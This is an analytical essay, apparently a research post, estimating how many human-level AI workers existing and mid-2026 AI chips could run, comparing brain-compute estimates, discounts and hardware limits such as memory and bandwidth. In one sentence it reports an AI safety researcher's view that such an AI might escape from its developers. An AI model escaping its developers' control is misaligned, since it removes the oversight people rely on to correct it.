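Tom Davidson's report on AI takeoff contains the largest count. In a passage quoted in *Counting AGIs*, he supposes that a human-level AI takes 10^36 FLOP to train and 10^16 FLOP/s to run. If training uses 10% of the world's computation for a year, the total for that year is 10^37 FLOP. He then supposes that another 10% of it, 10^36 FLOP, runs AIs that do software research:

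10^36 FLOP / 3.2 × 10^7 seconds = 3.2 × 10^28 FLOP/s

3.2 × 10^28 / 10^16 = 3.2 × 10^12 workers

The arithmetic is right, but the numerator is about 700,000 times the combined peak performance of all the AI chips running in mid-2026. Much of it would come from better algorithms rather than hardware. These count as extra FLOP because Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* measures training requirements by the computation they would take with 2020 algorithms. A summary of the report from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software.

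Davidson argued that a world with enough computation for three trillion AI researchers could use some of it to let less capable AIs do more computation on each task. This would shorten the training run needed for human-level AI, so the world could reach it earlier. He was not predicting that there would be three trillion AI researchers.

### When a larger brain estimate does not lower the count

Karnofsky and Davidson both divide the computation that trains a human-level AI by the computation that runs one. Davidson's brain estimate is a hundred times Karnofsky's, but his training figure is a million times larger, so his count is ten thousand times higher.

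The two inputs are related. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, an explanation of Cotra's method, describes estimating the brain's computation as its first step. A higher brain estimate means a larger model, which usually takes more computation to train. If training takes as much computation as running the model for D seconds, and the developer does it in T seconds, the number of copies its chips can run afterwards is:

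N = (B × D / T) / B = D / T

If training a human-level AI takes B × D FLOP, where B is the brain's FLOP/s and D is a fixed number of seconds, then B cancels when the developers' compute is divided by B to count copies. A higher brain estimate therefore delays the first human-level AI until developers have more chips, but does not reduce the number of copies they can run when it arrives. If larger models also need more training data, D rises with B, and so does the number of copies. Karnofsky's figures imply a D of 10^16 seconds, and Davidson's imply 10^20.

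Davidson's economic model gives a similar result. The world usually becomes able to run 10 billion human-level AIs less than two years after it trains the first one, partly because a world with enough compute to train that AI already has enough chips to run a huge number of copies. If training takes little compute, however, AI could be able to do every task before there are enough chips to replace all the workers.

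The counts below are for the number of workers that a known stock of chips could run, so a tenfold higher brain estimate means a tenth as many workers. For the number of workers when human-level AI first arrives, the same increase may mean a later date rather than fewer workers.

### All the world's chips at 10^14

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that *Counting AGIs* included too little hardware and used too high a figure for the brain's FLOP/s. For most planning purposes, he wrote, one should divide all the world's computing power, including home computers, by 10^14 FLOP/s. He thought a human-level AI would soon be running on most of the world's chips, because its code might leak, it might escape from its developers, or other companies might build the same thing. He did not expect such an AI to be a language model, so his approach and the one in *Counting AGIs* partly estimate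 different things.

Byrnes explained his brain figure in an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He gave a 75% chance that a human-level AI could run on one high-end gaming computer from January 2023, after developers had spent a few years making the AI efficient. The graphics card he had in mind does 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and he called 10^14 FLOP/s a "very conservative upper bound" on what the AI would need.

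His rule gives 450 million workers for the data-centre chips running in mid-2026, assuming they run at peak speed. Every million gaming cards of that type would add 830,000 workers.

A reader replying to the same post accepted that about 10^14 spikes arrive at the brain's synapses each second but thought a graphics card would need about 10^17 FLOP/s to imitate them. The cortex's connections are sparse and the card works best on dense blocks of numbers, so it would have to process about 10^15 synapses, mostly zeros, to cover 10^14 real ones. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the mid-2026 chips would equal only 450,000 workers.

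Byrnes and this reader agree about how many signals the brain sends, but their counts differ by a factor of a thousand because they disagree about how well an AI chip's arithmetic suits a brain-like program. Better software or different chips might settle this, but more neuroscience would not. The objection would be much weaker against software that does the brain's tasks without copying its sparse connections.

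### The published counts with the same divisor

The table repeats each division with a brain estimate of 10^15. For Byrnes, it uses the AI chips running in mid-2026.

| Count | Numerator, FLOP/s | Brain estimate used | Result | Result at 10^15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace, lower hardware figure | 2 × 10^20 | 10^18 | 200 | 200,000 |
| Grace, higher hardware figure | 1.5 × 10^21 | 10^18 | 1,500 | 1.5 million |
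| *Counting AGIs*, 2025 | 2.8 × 10^19 | 10^15 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| *Counting AGIs*, 2030 | 2.2 × 10^22 | 10^15 | 22 million | 22 million |
| Karnofsky | 3.2 × 10^22 | 10^14 | 317 million | 32 million |
| Byrnes's rule | 4.5 × 10^22 | 10^14 | 450 million | 45 million |
| Davidson | 3.2 × 10^28 | 10^16 | 3.2 trillion | 32 trillion |

Excluding Davidson's hypothetical, the highest count is about 2 million times the lowest. Using the same brain estimate for every count reduces that ratio to 1,600. Most of the remaining difference comes from comparing one developer's training cluster in 2025 with the whole world's chips in 2026.

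### The count in mid-2026

The second column below shows 4.5 × 10^22 operations per second, the middle of the range for chips running in mid-2026, divided by each brain estimate. The third repeats the division with the 9 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^22 operations per second left after the discounts for installation, number format and utilisation. The last column assumes one leading developer has a tenth of the discounted compute.

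| Brain estimate, FLOP/s | All running chips at peak | All running chips after discounts | One leading developer after discounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 4.5 billion | 90 million–1.5 billion | 9 million–150 million |
| 10^14 | 450 million | 9 million–150 million | 900,000–15 million |
| 10^15 | 45 million | 900,000–15 million | 90,000–1.5 million |
| 10^16 | 4.5 million | 90,000–1.5 million | 9,000–150,000 |
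| 10^17 | 450,000 | 9,000–150,000 | 900–15,000 |
| 10^21 | 45 | 1–15 | 0–1 |

The chips running at the end of 2025 had a peak of 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, which gives 3.2 billion, 32 million and 320,000 workers for brain estimates of 10^13, 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP/s. The last row of the table is outside the usual range, but Carlsmith gave up to a 10% chance that 10^21 FLOP/s would not be enough to match the brain. In that case, the chips would equal fewer than 32 workers.

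The brain estimate also determines what a worker would cost. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the cost of running a brain at about $10 an hour, since an A100 chip rented for $1 an hour and delivered about 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of what a 10^15 FLOP/s brain would need. Davidson adds that he uses the brain figure only "to the extent that's a meaningful concept". At the same prices, a worker would cost 10 cents an hour if the brain runs at 10^13 FLOP/s and $1,000 an hour if it runs at 10^17. Few employers would pay $1,000 an hour for ordinary office work, so if the highest estimates are right, chip owners would probably use most of their chips for something else.

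### Why the divisor dominates

The inputs to the count multiply and divide, which makes their uncertainties easiest to compare as logarithms. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power of ten that equals it, so the logarithm of 10^15 is 15. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum:

log N = log C + log u + log s − log B

Variance measures how widely a quantity's possible values are spread. When independent quantities are added, the variance of the result equals the total of their individual variances. If the inputs' distributions have the same shape and their ranges cover the same probability, such as 90%, each input's variance is proportional to the square of its range's width.

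The table uses illustrative widths, in orders of magnitude. A width of 0.7 means the highest plausible value is five times the lowest, and a width of 0.3 means it is twice the lowest.

| Input | Width | Width squared | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain estimate | 4 | 16 | 94.2% |
| Utilisation | 0.7 | 0.49 | 2.9% |
| Share of chips running AI workers | 0.6 | 0.36 | 2.1% |
| Number format | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.5% |
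| Chips in operation | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.2% |

The brain estimate accounts for about 94% of the variance in the logarithm of the worker count. This assumes that between a quarter and all of the chips run AI workers, a range of 0.6 orders of magnitude. If the share could be as low as a tenth, the figure for one developer, the brain estimate would still account for about 90%.

Most of the uncertainty in the count comes from B, the brain's FLOP/s. The combined width of all five inputs, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares, is 4.12 orders of magnitude. Perfect information about the world's AI chips and how their owners used them would reduce this only to 4. Knowing B exactly, with no new information about the chips, would reduce it to 0.99, so the highest estimate of the count would be just under ten times the lowest.

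This calculation assumes equal confidence in all the ranges. If the true brain figure were known to lie between 10^13 and 10^15, where several methods overlap, its range would span two orders of magnitude and account for 80% of the variance. That range would have to shrink to one order of magnitude before the four chip inputs together contributed as much variance as the brain figure.

The calculation also treats the inputs as independent, which is not quite right. If a high B makes AI workers expensive, a smaller share of chips will run them. A high B then lowers the count by both raising the divisor and reducing the share, so the spread of possible counts is wider than the table implies.

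### The range in years of chip growth

Another way to measure the brain range is to ask how long the chip stock would take to grow by the same factor. At Epoch AI's average rate since 2022, 3.3 times a year, the time to grow ten-thousandfold is:

log 10,000 / log 3.3 = 4 / 0.52 = 7.7 years

If one person is sure B is 10^13 and another is sure it is 10^17, the second expects any given number of workers 7.7 years later than the first. The gap is ten years at the slower recent growth rate of 2.5 times a year, and 11.4 years at the rate of 2.25 times a year assumed in AI 2027's compute forecast.

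That forecast also suggests that global AI compute is much better understood than the brain's FLOP/s. In April 2025 it predicted a world stock of 18 million H100e by the end of the year, and Epoch AI later estimated that makers had sold about 20 million. A 10% error in the chip stock equals about five weeks of growth. Eight months is a short time for a forecast, so the figure of 100 million H100e for the end of 2027 is a harder test. But even if the stock were half that size, the count would be off by a factor of two, compared with a factor of ten thousand from the brain estimate.

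### The mean and the median

Because the counts range so widely, the result depends heavily on the kind of average used. *Counting AGIs* averages all the counts from its first four methods, across all years, and gets 2.8 billion workers. When it leaves out the ten highest and ten lowest counts, the average falls to 61 million, 46 times lower. The highest count in the post, 38.6 billion, adds as much to an ordinary average as 38,600 counts of one million.

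A brain-based count has the same problem. Suppose for the moment that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is a 90% interval for B, and that B follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median is 10^15. In a bell curve, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, so the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of B is:

σ = ln 10,000 / (2 × 1.645) = 9.21 / 3.29 = 2.80

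The mean of a lognormal quantity is e^(σ²/2) times its median, which here is a factor of about 50. For the chips running at peak in mid-2026, the median count is 45 million and the mean count is about 2.3 billion.

The mean is a poor guide to how many workers to expect. Under the same assumptions, the count would reach 2.3 billion only 8% of the time. Half of the mean comes from values of B below 4 × 10^11 FLOP/s. These values are far below the brain range, and the assumed distribution gives them a combined probability of about 1 in 400. At 4 × 10^11 FLOP/s, a single H100 would equal 5,000 people.

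The count also depends on whether B is averaged before or after dividing. Averaging B first gives a mean brain estimate of 5 × 10^16 and a count of about 900,000. Dividing first and then averaging the counts gives 2.3 billion, which is 2,500 times as many, with the same chips and the same beliefs about the brain.

The mean is the right number for estimating the expected total of anything proportional to the number of workers, but their value is unlikely to be proportional. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson notes that going from 100 billion to 1 trillion human-level AIs might increase economic output by much less than a factor of two, because buildings, machines and other physical inputs would limit what they could do. In his growth model, output rises only about fourfold if cognitive labour becomes infinite while everything else stays fixed. The extreme counts that dominate the mean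 would therefore add little to the expected benefit.

Carlsmith's range is not a 90% interval, and the probabilities he did give allow a much wider spread. A lognormal distribution with its median at 10^15 FLOP/s and 10% of its probability above 10^21 would make the mean worker count about 10^25 times the median. Carlsmith's doubts were mostly about whether the brain might need far more computation than his central figure. A curve that is symmetrical on a log scale makes it equally likely that the brain needs far less, and the cases where it needs almost none produce an absurd number of workers.

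Giving a separate count for each brain estimate, as the table for mid-2026 does, avoids this problem. Anyone who needs a single number should use the median and give the range with it.

### Which conclusions survive the range

A conclusion about the number of AI workers is safe if it is true for every plausible brain estimate. The way to test this is to find the largest B at which the conclusion still holds. Since a brain running all week supplies the hours of 4.2 people with 40-hour jobs, the largest B for a group of H such people is:

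B = (useful FLOP/s × 4.2) / H

The number of AI researchers is a useful comparison because many arguments about rapid AI progress depend on AI systems outnumbering them. *Counting AGIs* estimates that there are between thousands and tens of thousands, and the table uses 50,000. The table also uses that post's figure of 135 million full-time workers in the United States and Cold Takes' figure of 5 billion people of working age. The low column applies the harshest discounts to the chips running in mid-2026, and the high column applies the mildest.

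| Conclusion | Largest B, harshest discounts | Largest B, mildest discounts |
|---|---|---|
| The world's AI chips could supply more labour than 50,000 AI researchers | 8 × 10^16 | 1.3 × 10^18 |
| One leading developer's chips could do so | 8 × 10^15 | 1.3 × 10^17 |
| The world's AI chips could supply more labour than all full-time workers in the United States | 3 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^14 |
| The world's AI chips could supply more labour than everyone of working age | 8 × 10^11 | 1.3 × 10^13 |

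If we had human-level software that needed no more computation than a brain, the world's existing chips could almost certainly run more AI workers than there are people now doing AI research. This holds across almost the whole range of estimates. It fails only if B, the brain's FLOP/s, is close to 10^17 and every discount is at its worst.

The same conclusion is less secure for a single developer, the case that matters for arguments about a company automating its own research. With the mildest discounts it holds for every B in the range, but with the harshest it holds only if B is below 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's central figure and the estimates of Moravec and Drexler are all below that threshold. The developer would also have to use all its chips to run the AI researchers, leaving none for their experiments.

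Claims about national workforces depend on the brain estimate. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the chips of mid-2026 would supply the labour of about 63 million people even with the mildest discounts, too few to replace the full-time workforce of the United States. At 10^14 FLOP/s, they could replace that workforce nearly five times over with the mildest discounts, but less than a third of it with the harshest. Byrnes and Carlsmith could therefore agree on every fact about the chips and still disagree on whether enough hardware already exists to match the American workforce.

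The claim that AI workers could outnumber the human workforce holds only if the brain estimate, B, is at the bottom of the usual range and the discounts are the mildest, or if B is below that range. The workforce is somewhat smaller than the 5 billion people of working age because not all of them have jobs, but lowering the threshold by a third would raise the largest B that supports the claim only to about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

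Growth could change this within a decade. If the stock kept growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, which is doubtful, then under the mildest discounts the chips would supply more labour than 5 billion people by about 2031 if B is 10^15, and by about 2036 if B is 10^17. Under the harshest discounts, the dates would be about 2034 and 2039.

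## Arguments for and against using the brain as the divisor

Dividing by a brain estimate treats the brain's computation as the amount needed to run one AI worker. Carlsmith, whose work most recent counts rely on, makes a weaker claim. He estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can, given the right software. He says this is not the number of FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain.

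### Enough and equivalent

Carlsmith uses a bridge analogy to illustrate the difference between enough compute and the minimum. A builder who counts the bricks in an old bridge learns how many are enough for a new one, but not how much lower the minimum is, because the builder has studied only one example and knows nothing about the limits of bridge design.

Now suppose the old bridge is steel. The builder can still work out how many bricks would do the job of a given amount of steel, and so arrive at a sufficient number. But no number of bricks is "equivalent" to a steel bridge until the builder decides what the two bridges must have in common. The same goes for a brain and a chip. In an appendix, Carlsmith sorts the possible meanings of equivalence into four groups:

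| Meaning | The number it refers to | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance alone | The fewest FLOP/s with which any software could do the brain's tasks | Brains and existing AI give only indirect evidence about the best possible software |
| Brain-like performance | The fewest FLOP/s for software that also works somewhat as the brain does | Any rule for how similar it must be looks arbitrary |
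| Findable systems | The FLOP/s of software that people could actually create | Someone has to predict what research and training will produce |
| Analogy with computers | The FLOP/s the brain "performs", in the sense that a chip performs them | The brain has no standard operation to count |

The trouble with brain-likeness also arises for machines that engineers understand completely. Carlsmith imagines someone playing Donkey Kong on an MOS 6502, an early microprocessor, and asks how many FLOP/s it would take to run the game the way that chip does. A simulation could copy every transistor, only the logic gates, or only the larger units that do the arithmetic. Each choice gives a different number, and none is the correct one. For the brain, simulating every molecule is presumably unnecessary, but a program that kept only the division of work between the two hemispheres, and did everything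 else as efficiently as possible, would hardly be brain-like. Carlsmith finds no principled way to choose a level of detail between these extremes.

Paul Christiano suggested testing any definition of the brain's FLOP/s by applying it to an ordinary chip, where it should give the number of FLOP/s the chip actually performs. A definition that requires simulating the chip's transistors fails, because the simulation takes far more arithmetic than the chip does. Carlsmith finds that one definition does fairly well. It defines a machine's FLOP/s as the number needed to cover every useful task that an arbitrarily skilled programmer could make the machine do. For a V100 chip, this gives the actual figure of 10^14. Applying the definition to a brain requires deciding what counts as programming. It could mean teaching a person through speech and reading, or adjusting synapses directly, though enough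 adjustment would turn the brain into a different device.

For counting workers, the relevant figure is the FLOP/s that findable systems need, because chip owners can run only software that somebody has created. Carlsmith also prefers this meaning for forecasting AI, and specifically the FLOP/s of the first human-built systems that can do the tasks. He considers estimates based on machines that do part of the brain's work especially relevant to that figure, and estimates based on synapses or energy limits less relevant. That counts in favour of Moravec's and Drexler's methods, despite their other weaknesses.

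### When the count is a floor

The most efficient possible software uses no more compute than brain-like software or the first software people build, since each of those is one way of doing the tasks. But the first software people build could use more or less compute than brain-like software.

If B really is enough, and the chips have the necessary memory and connections, the count N is therefore a floor for ideal software. With the software engineers actually find, the number of workers is:

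actual workers = N × B / (FLOP/s that the software needs per worker)

The count would fall by a factor of 100 if AI software needed 100 times the brain's FLOP/s to match one human worker, and rise by the same factor if it needed a hundredth.

Christiano told Carlsmith that there are probably some tasks the brain performs nearly as efficiently as possible while using most of its resources. If he is right, no software could do those tasks with much less computation than the brain's FLOP/s figure. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

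He did give probabilities for one kind of brain-like model. It has a unit for each neuron and a connection for each synapse, and these play roughly the same roles as in the brain.

| FLOP/s needed for this model | Probability |
|---|---|
| Less than 10^13 | 15% |
| 10^13–10^15 | 30% |
| 10^15–10^17 | 30% |
| 10^17–10^21 | 20% |
| More than 10^21 | 5% |

The usual range of brain estimates covers only 60% of this distribution. If, as in the table, the brain-like model has a 25% chance of needing more than 10^17 FLOP/s, ideal software has at most the same chance. Dividing by 10^17 then gives a count that is at least 75% likely to be a true lower bound. For the mid-2026 chips at peak speed, that count is 450,000 workers.

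### The brain as a proven example

The basic reason for using the brain as the divisor is that it is the only physical system known to perform the full range of human cognitive tasks. Carlsmith thinks it is far from the only possible one. Researchers can also study the brain before anyone has built human-level software, and the estimate of its FLOP/s does not change with every new AI model.

In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues that the brain's computation is a good upper bound on what a human-level AI would need. He sets a high standard, requiring the AI to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, but he allows people three years to make it efficient after the method for building it becomes widely known.

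Optimists expect engineers to beat the brain's efficiency by a wide margin, since evolution barely selected for writing code or inventing technology. Pessimists expect AI to remain less efficient than the brain for a long time, because evolution has filled the brain with finely tuned machinery. Byrnes mostly rejects the pessimistic view. He accepts that some fine-tuning exists but thinks a small team of programmers could reproduce it by trial and error. He mostly disagrees with the optimistic view too, because he usually finds the brain's design better than the proposed alternatives.

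Byrnes expects savings mainly because imitating a machine takes more computation than doing its job. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few clock cycles, but it would take orders of magnitude longer to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Byrnes also cites the Super Nintendo, a video game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to imitate it perfectly struggled to make his program keep up on a 3-gigahertz computer, which is a thousand times faster. Rougher imitations had run the same games on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s.

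By analogy, Byrnes would cut the estimate for simulating neurons by perhaps a factor of 100, though he says he has no justification for that number. The examples support a reduction but don't show how large it should be. The people who wrote the rough imitations knew what the console was supposed to do, whereas neuroscientists don't know what most circuits in the brain are doing. Byrnes thinks a related problem is the most likely way for him to be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. Researchers might miss a principle that lets the brain run on little computation, and use brute force instead.

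Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus did not treat the brain as an upper bound. In early 2023, their median forecast, out of 108, was that a human-level AI would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. At that figure, the mid-2026 chips would equal 150,000 workers. Byrnes called this figure too high by at least three and a half orders of magnitude. He suspected that the forecasters expected no important new algorithms, or had in mind a very large language model that could pass Metaculus's easier test by brute force.

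### Cotra's adjustment

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, starts from an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s but adjusts for the quality of the software. TAI means transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her central estimate is that a transformative model would use 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second" (a second of work at human speed), ten times her central estimate for the brain.

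She bases the factor of ten on a judgement of how sophisticated the neural networks of 2020 seemed, not on a measurement. The factor lowers every count tenfold, for example from 45 million workers to 4.5 million for the mid-2026 chips at peak speed. Better designs since 2020 would justify a smaller factor, perhaps one below 1. Astral Codex Ten, explaining her method, calls it "Unclear" whether a human-level AI would also need the brain's 10^15 operations per second.

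Cotra also estimated how many parameters this model would have. Typical networks do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and she expected the model to run 0.1 to 10 times a second. She based that rate on how often synapses receive spikes and how fast people talk, read and react. Multiplying the ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model using 10^16 FLOP/s would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

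Five H100s running at peak speed could do this model's arithmetic, but storing its parameters at one byte each would fill the memory of 3,750 H100s.

### Brain emulations

The brain is a suitable divisor for counting brain emulations, because the software repeats the brain's activity. But B must then be the FLOP/s needed to run the emulation, which may be far more than the FLOP/s needed to do the brain's tasks. Carlsmith cites a 2009 estimate by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues that simulating a human brain in real time would take more than 10^18 FLOP/s, and an estimate by Henry Markram of about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s for a simulation that follows individual molecules. At peak speed, the mid-2026 chips could run fewer than 45,000 of the simpler simulations and none of the molecular ones.

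### Senses, movement and the body

Dividing by the whole brain's FLOP/s includes the computation the brain uses for smell and balance, which an AI that writes reports doesn't need. The visual cortex alone makes up about 18% of the neocortex, according to Byrnes.

Excluding brain processing that is irrelevant to work would probably make only a modest difference. Byrnes guesses that such processing, smell for example, accounts for a factor of about two. Even if 90% of the brain's computation served the body, removing it would lower B by one order of magnitude, while the usual range for B spans four. It is also hard to say which parts to remove. Several experts told Carlsmith that the traditional picture of each region having its own specialised task is inaccurate. And many jobs require vision, even if only to read a chart or find a button on a screen.

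The brain figure could also be too low because it leaves out the rest of the body. Some human tasks depend partly on information processing outside the brain, which Carlsmith doesn't count. An AI doing a plumber's job would need a robot, and perhaps extra computation to replace the processing done by the plumber's body. This matters less for office work, because the AI can use the same documents and software as a person.

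### Learning on the job

Brain estimates include the computation used for learning, but developers usually fix a model's weights before releasing it. Dividing by the full brain figure therefore allots each AI worker compute for learning that the released model does not do.

The effect of leaving out learning depends on how the brain learns. If learning takes as much compute as transmitting spikes, as in Carlsmith's upper budget, leaving it out halves the total for the two. But if learning took 10^17 FLOP/s, because every synapse needed an update each millisecond, and everything else took 10^15, a fixed model would need about a hundredth as much compute as one that learned like a brain.

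On the other hand, a system that never learns may not be equivalent to a human worker. Byrnes thinks people's most important advantage over AI is that they can work out how to do unfamiliar tasks. A fixed model can do some of this using information in the text it is reading. The brain may have a similar ability, since Carlsmith notes that ordinary signalling between neurons might account for part of what people call learning and memory. A count of fixed models therefore best suits jobs in which a worker can look up or write down whatever is new.

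The comparison with brains also has an awkward consequence for training. Byrnes points out that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of the engineer's work. Karnofsky's figure for AI was several hundred million times. If a model could learn as cheaply as a person, its training would take as much computation as running it for 20 years, or 6.3 × 10^8 seconds. A developer that finished the training in 100 days could then run this many copies on the same chips:

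(6.3 × 10^8) / (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 73

Karnofsky's assumptions give 1.2 billion copies for a training run of the same length. Anyone who assumes that an AI needs about as much compute to run as a brain, but vastly more training, is using the brain to estimate only the compute for running the AI. That assumption could still be right. Carl Shulman, an AI researcher whom Byrnes mentions, has argued that a human-sized brain would ideally learn for millions of years, but people die long before that. Byrnes doubts that this explains most of the difference in training.

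### Evolution and engineering

The brain is built from slow, noisy cells and runs on about 20 watts, whereas engineers can use much faster parts and far more power. An AI worker that used a thousand times as much power as a brain would cost only $2 an hour in electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Some of the brain's machinery may exist only because of its biological limits. For example, Byrnes believes the whole cerebellum exists to cope with how slowly neurons send signals.

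Evolution also had little time to adapt the brain to modern work. Christiano made this point in 2018, saying that a brain designed to play chess could be much smaller than an insect's. Byrnes checked the comparison and found it plausible. A network that plays chess at a superhuman level probably has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses. If office work resembled chess, the brain's FLOP/s would be far too high a divisor. Christiano thought science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but he did not know how much better.

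The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has gone much further, suggesting that a superintelligence could probably write human-level software for a 286, a computer chip from 1982. Byrnes doubts this, partly because even a few operations on every pixel of a live video would be too much for that chip.

The program in the chess example does only one thing, while the brain figure is meant to cover everything a person can do. That makes the brain figure a better divisor when AI replaces whole employees than when it automates single tasks. Tight energy limits may also have led evolution to efficient designs that engineers with cheap electricity have less reason to look for.

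### The first human-level systems

The first human-level AI might be so inefficient that it barely runs on the world's largest computer cluster. There would then be only one AI worker on the first day, regardless of how many FLOP/s the brain performs.

Byrnes answers that most experiments happen on small clusters, so a startup or a university group might discover a much better algorithm and reach human level with the computers it already has. That answer depends on a discovery that may not happen. He also thinks people should plan for the more efficient systems that come later, which is reasonable but doesn't help estimate how many workers there will be at the start. His own estimate applies three years after the method is widely known, and other brain-based counts should also come with a date.

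### Sparse signals

Carlsmith's estimates assume that inactive synapses require no computation, but AI chips still perform the corresponding multiplications by zero. He cites a white paper in which the chip company Cerebras says that ordinary hardware wastes 50% to 98% of its multiplications this way. A brain estimate that ignores zeros would then understate the number of multiplications such a chip has to perform by a factor of 2 to 50.

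A literal copy of the brain would waste even more compute. If each synapse receives one spike per second and the simulation runs in one-millisecond steps, 999 of every 1,000 synapses are inactive in each step.

Software written for chips can avoid most of this. For example, where a brain might represent an idea as a pattern of active cells scattered among many others, a programmer could give the idea a serial number. Developers of today's AI models also choose designs that suit their chips, so the objection mainly applies to counts of brain simulations.

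### Memory and bandwidth

A synapse both stores information and takes part in the calculation, whereas a chip has to fetch its weights from separate memory before using them. Jacob Cannell, who criticised a draft of Byrnes's post, considers this a fundamental difference. In an essay that Byrnes quotes, Cannell estimated that the graphics chips of 2022 could do about 1,000 operations in the time they took to fetch one byte. He put the ratio for brain-like hardware near one to one.

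Cannell's objection to running a brain-sized model on one gaming card follows from this ratio. A model with 10^14 synapses and 10^14 spikes per second must fetch about one byte per operation, or 10^14 bytes per second. An RTX 4090 can fetch 10^12 bytes per second, so the model would need about 100 cards, even though one card can do nearly all the arithmetic. The table also lists the memory needed to store the weights at one byte per synapse.

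| Resource | Needed by the model | RTX 4090s | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10^14 FLOP/s | 1.2 | 0.05 |
| Bandwidth | 10^14 bytes per second | 100 | 33 |
| Memory | 10^14 bytes | 4,200 | 1,250 |

Storage is the tightest limit, because 100 RTX 4090s could fetch the weights fast enough but could hold only about 2% of them.

Byrnes replies that the brain stores far less information than its number of synapses suggests. He originally estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes, which an RTX 4090 could read 100 times a second. As a check, he noted that a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second would accumulate 10 gigabytes in 25 years. He later raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The card could read 100 gigabytes ten times a second, but storing it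 would take five cards. Byrnes did not change his main conclusion.

Cannell thinks that compressing the information would make it more expensive to use. A compact model has to consult most of its weights for every answer, while a large, sparse one can consult only a few. Byrnes disagrees because GPT-3, which is much smaller than the brain, does not seem to use more computation. He compares running GPT-3 forwards and backwards once, which he puts at 3 × 10^11 FLOP, with 0.3 seconds of thought in a tenth of the cortex:

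10^14 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 3 × 10^12 FLOP

Byrnes's comparison makes GPT-3 ten times as efficient as the brain. But GPT-3's forward pass alone takes 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP, at the usual two FLOP per parameter, and the backward pass takes at least as much, so GPT-3 is at most about four times as efficient. It has no advantage if the brain runs at 10^13 FLOP/s. The comparison also assumes that one pass through GPT-3 achieves about as much as a brief human thought, which Byrnes calls only a vague analogy.

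A better reply, for anyone counting large numbers of workers, is that identical copies of a trained model have the same weights, so a chip can fetch each weight once and use it for many copies, just as it can for many users. Running about 330 copies together would be enough to bring an H100 to its peak speed. The copies can also share storage. The 1,250 H100s that hold one set of 10^14 weights can do enough arithmetic for 25,000 copies.

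Sharing weights between copies has limits. Each copy still needs its own working memory, and copies that learn separately can keep sharing weights only if they store their changes in a small separate file. A sparse model also benefits less, because its copies rarely need the same weight at the same moment. If each synapse is active in one time step out of 1,000, about 1,000 copies have to run in sync before reading every weight once for all of them takes less bandwidth than letting each copy fetch only the weights it needs.

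Everyone's synapses are different, so emulations of different people could not share weights and would each need a full set. Dividing the peak FLOP/s of the mid-2026 chips by 10^14 FLOP/s per brain gives 450 million brains. If those chips have as much bandwidth and memory per H100e as an H100, they could fetch weights fast enough for only about 680,000 different people, and store the weights of only about 18,000.

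## What running AI models shows about compute per worker

People now run AI models on tasks whose length in human working time is known, which gives a way to find the divisor without studying the brain:

FLOP/s per worker = (tokens × FLOP per token) / seconds a person would need

The result counts only the arithmetic the chips actually do. It can therefore replace B in the formula for N, which already reduces the chips' peak to account for utilisation.

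### What a brain budget buys in tokens

Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral (2026) released in November, has 1.05 trillion parameters and uses 52 billion of them for each token. At two FLOP per active parameter, it needs about 10^11 FLOP per token. The table shows how fast the model could produce text with the computation of one brain. The last column divides this by 8.4 tokens per second, the speed of human thought (380 words per minute) that Epoch AI uses to count digital workers.

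| Brain estimate, FLOP/s | Tokens per second | Multiple of human thinking speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 100 | 11 |
| 10^15 | 10,000 | 1,100 |
| 10^17 | 1,000,000 | 110,000 |

This compares two compute budgets and does not show that the model can do a person's job. If the model can't do a task, producing text at a thousand times the speed of human thought may not help.

An earlier LessWrong post, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, gives a similar figure. It assumes that each token takes 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP, so a brain's 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough for 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. But no single copy of a model could write that fast on the chips of the time. To produce a token, a large model has to do about 200 matrix multiplications one after another, and each takes at least 100 microseconds for the chip to run efficiently. That makes 20 milliseconds per token, or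 50 tokens per second. Producing 10,000 tokens per second would therefore take 200 copies running side by side.

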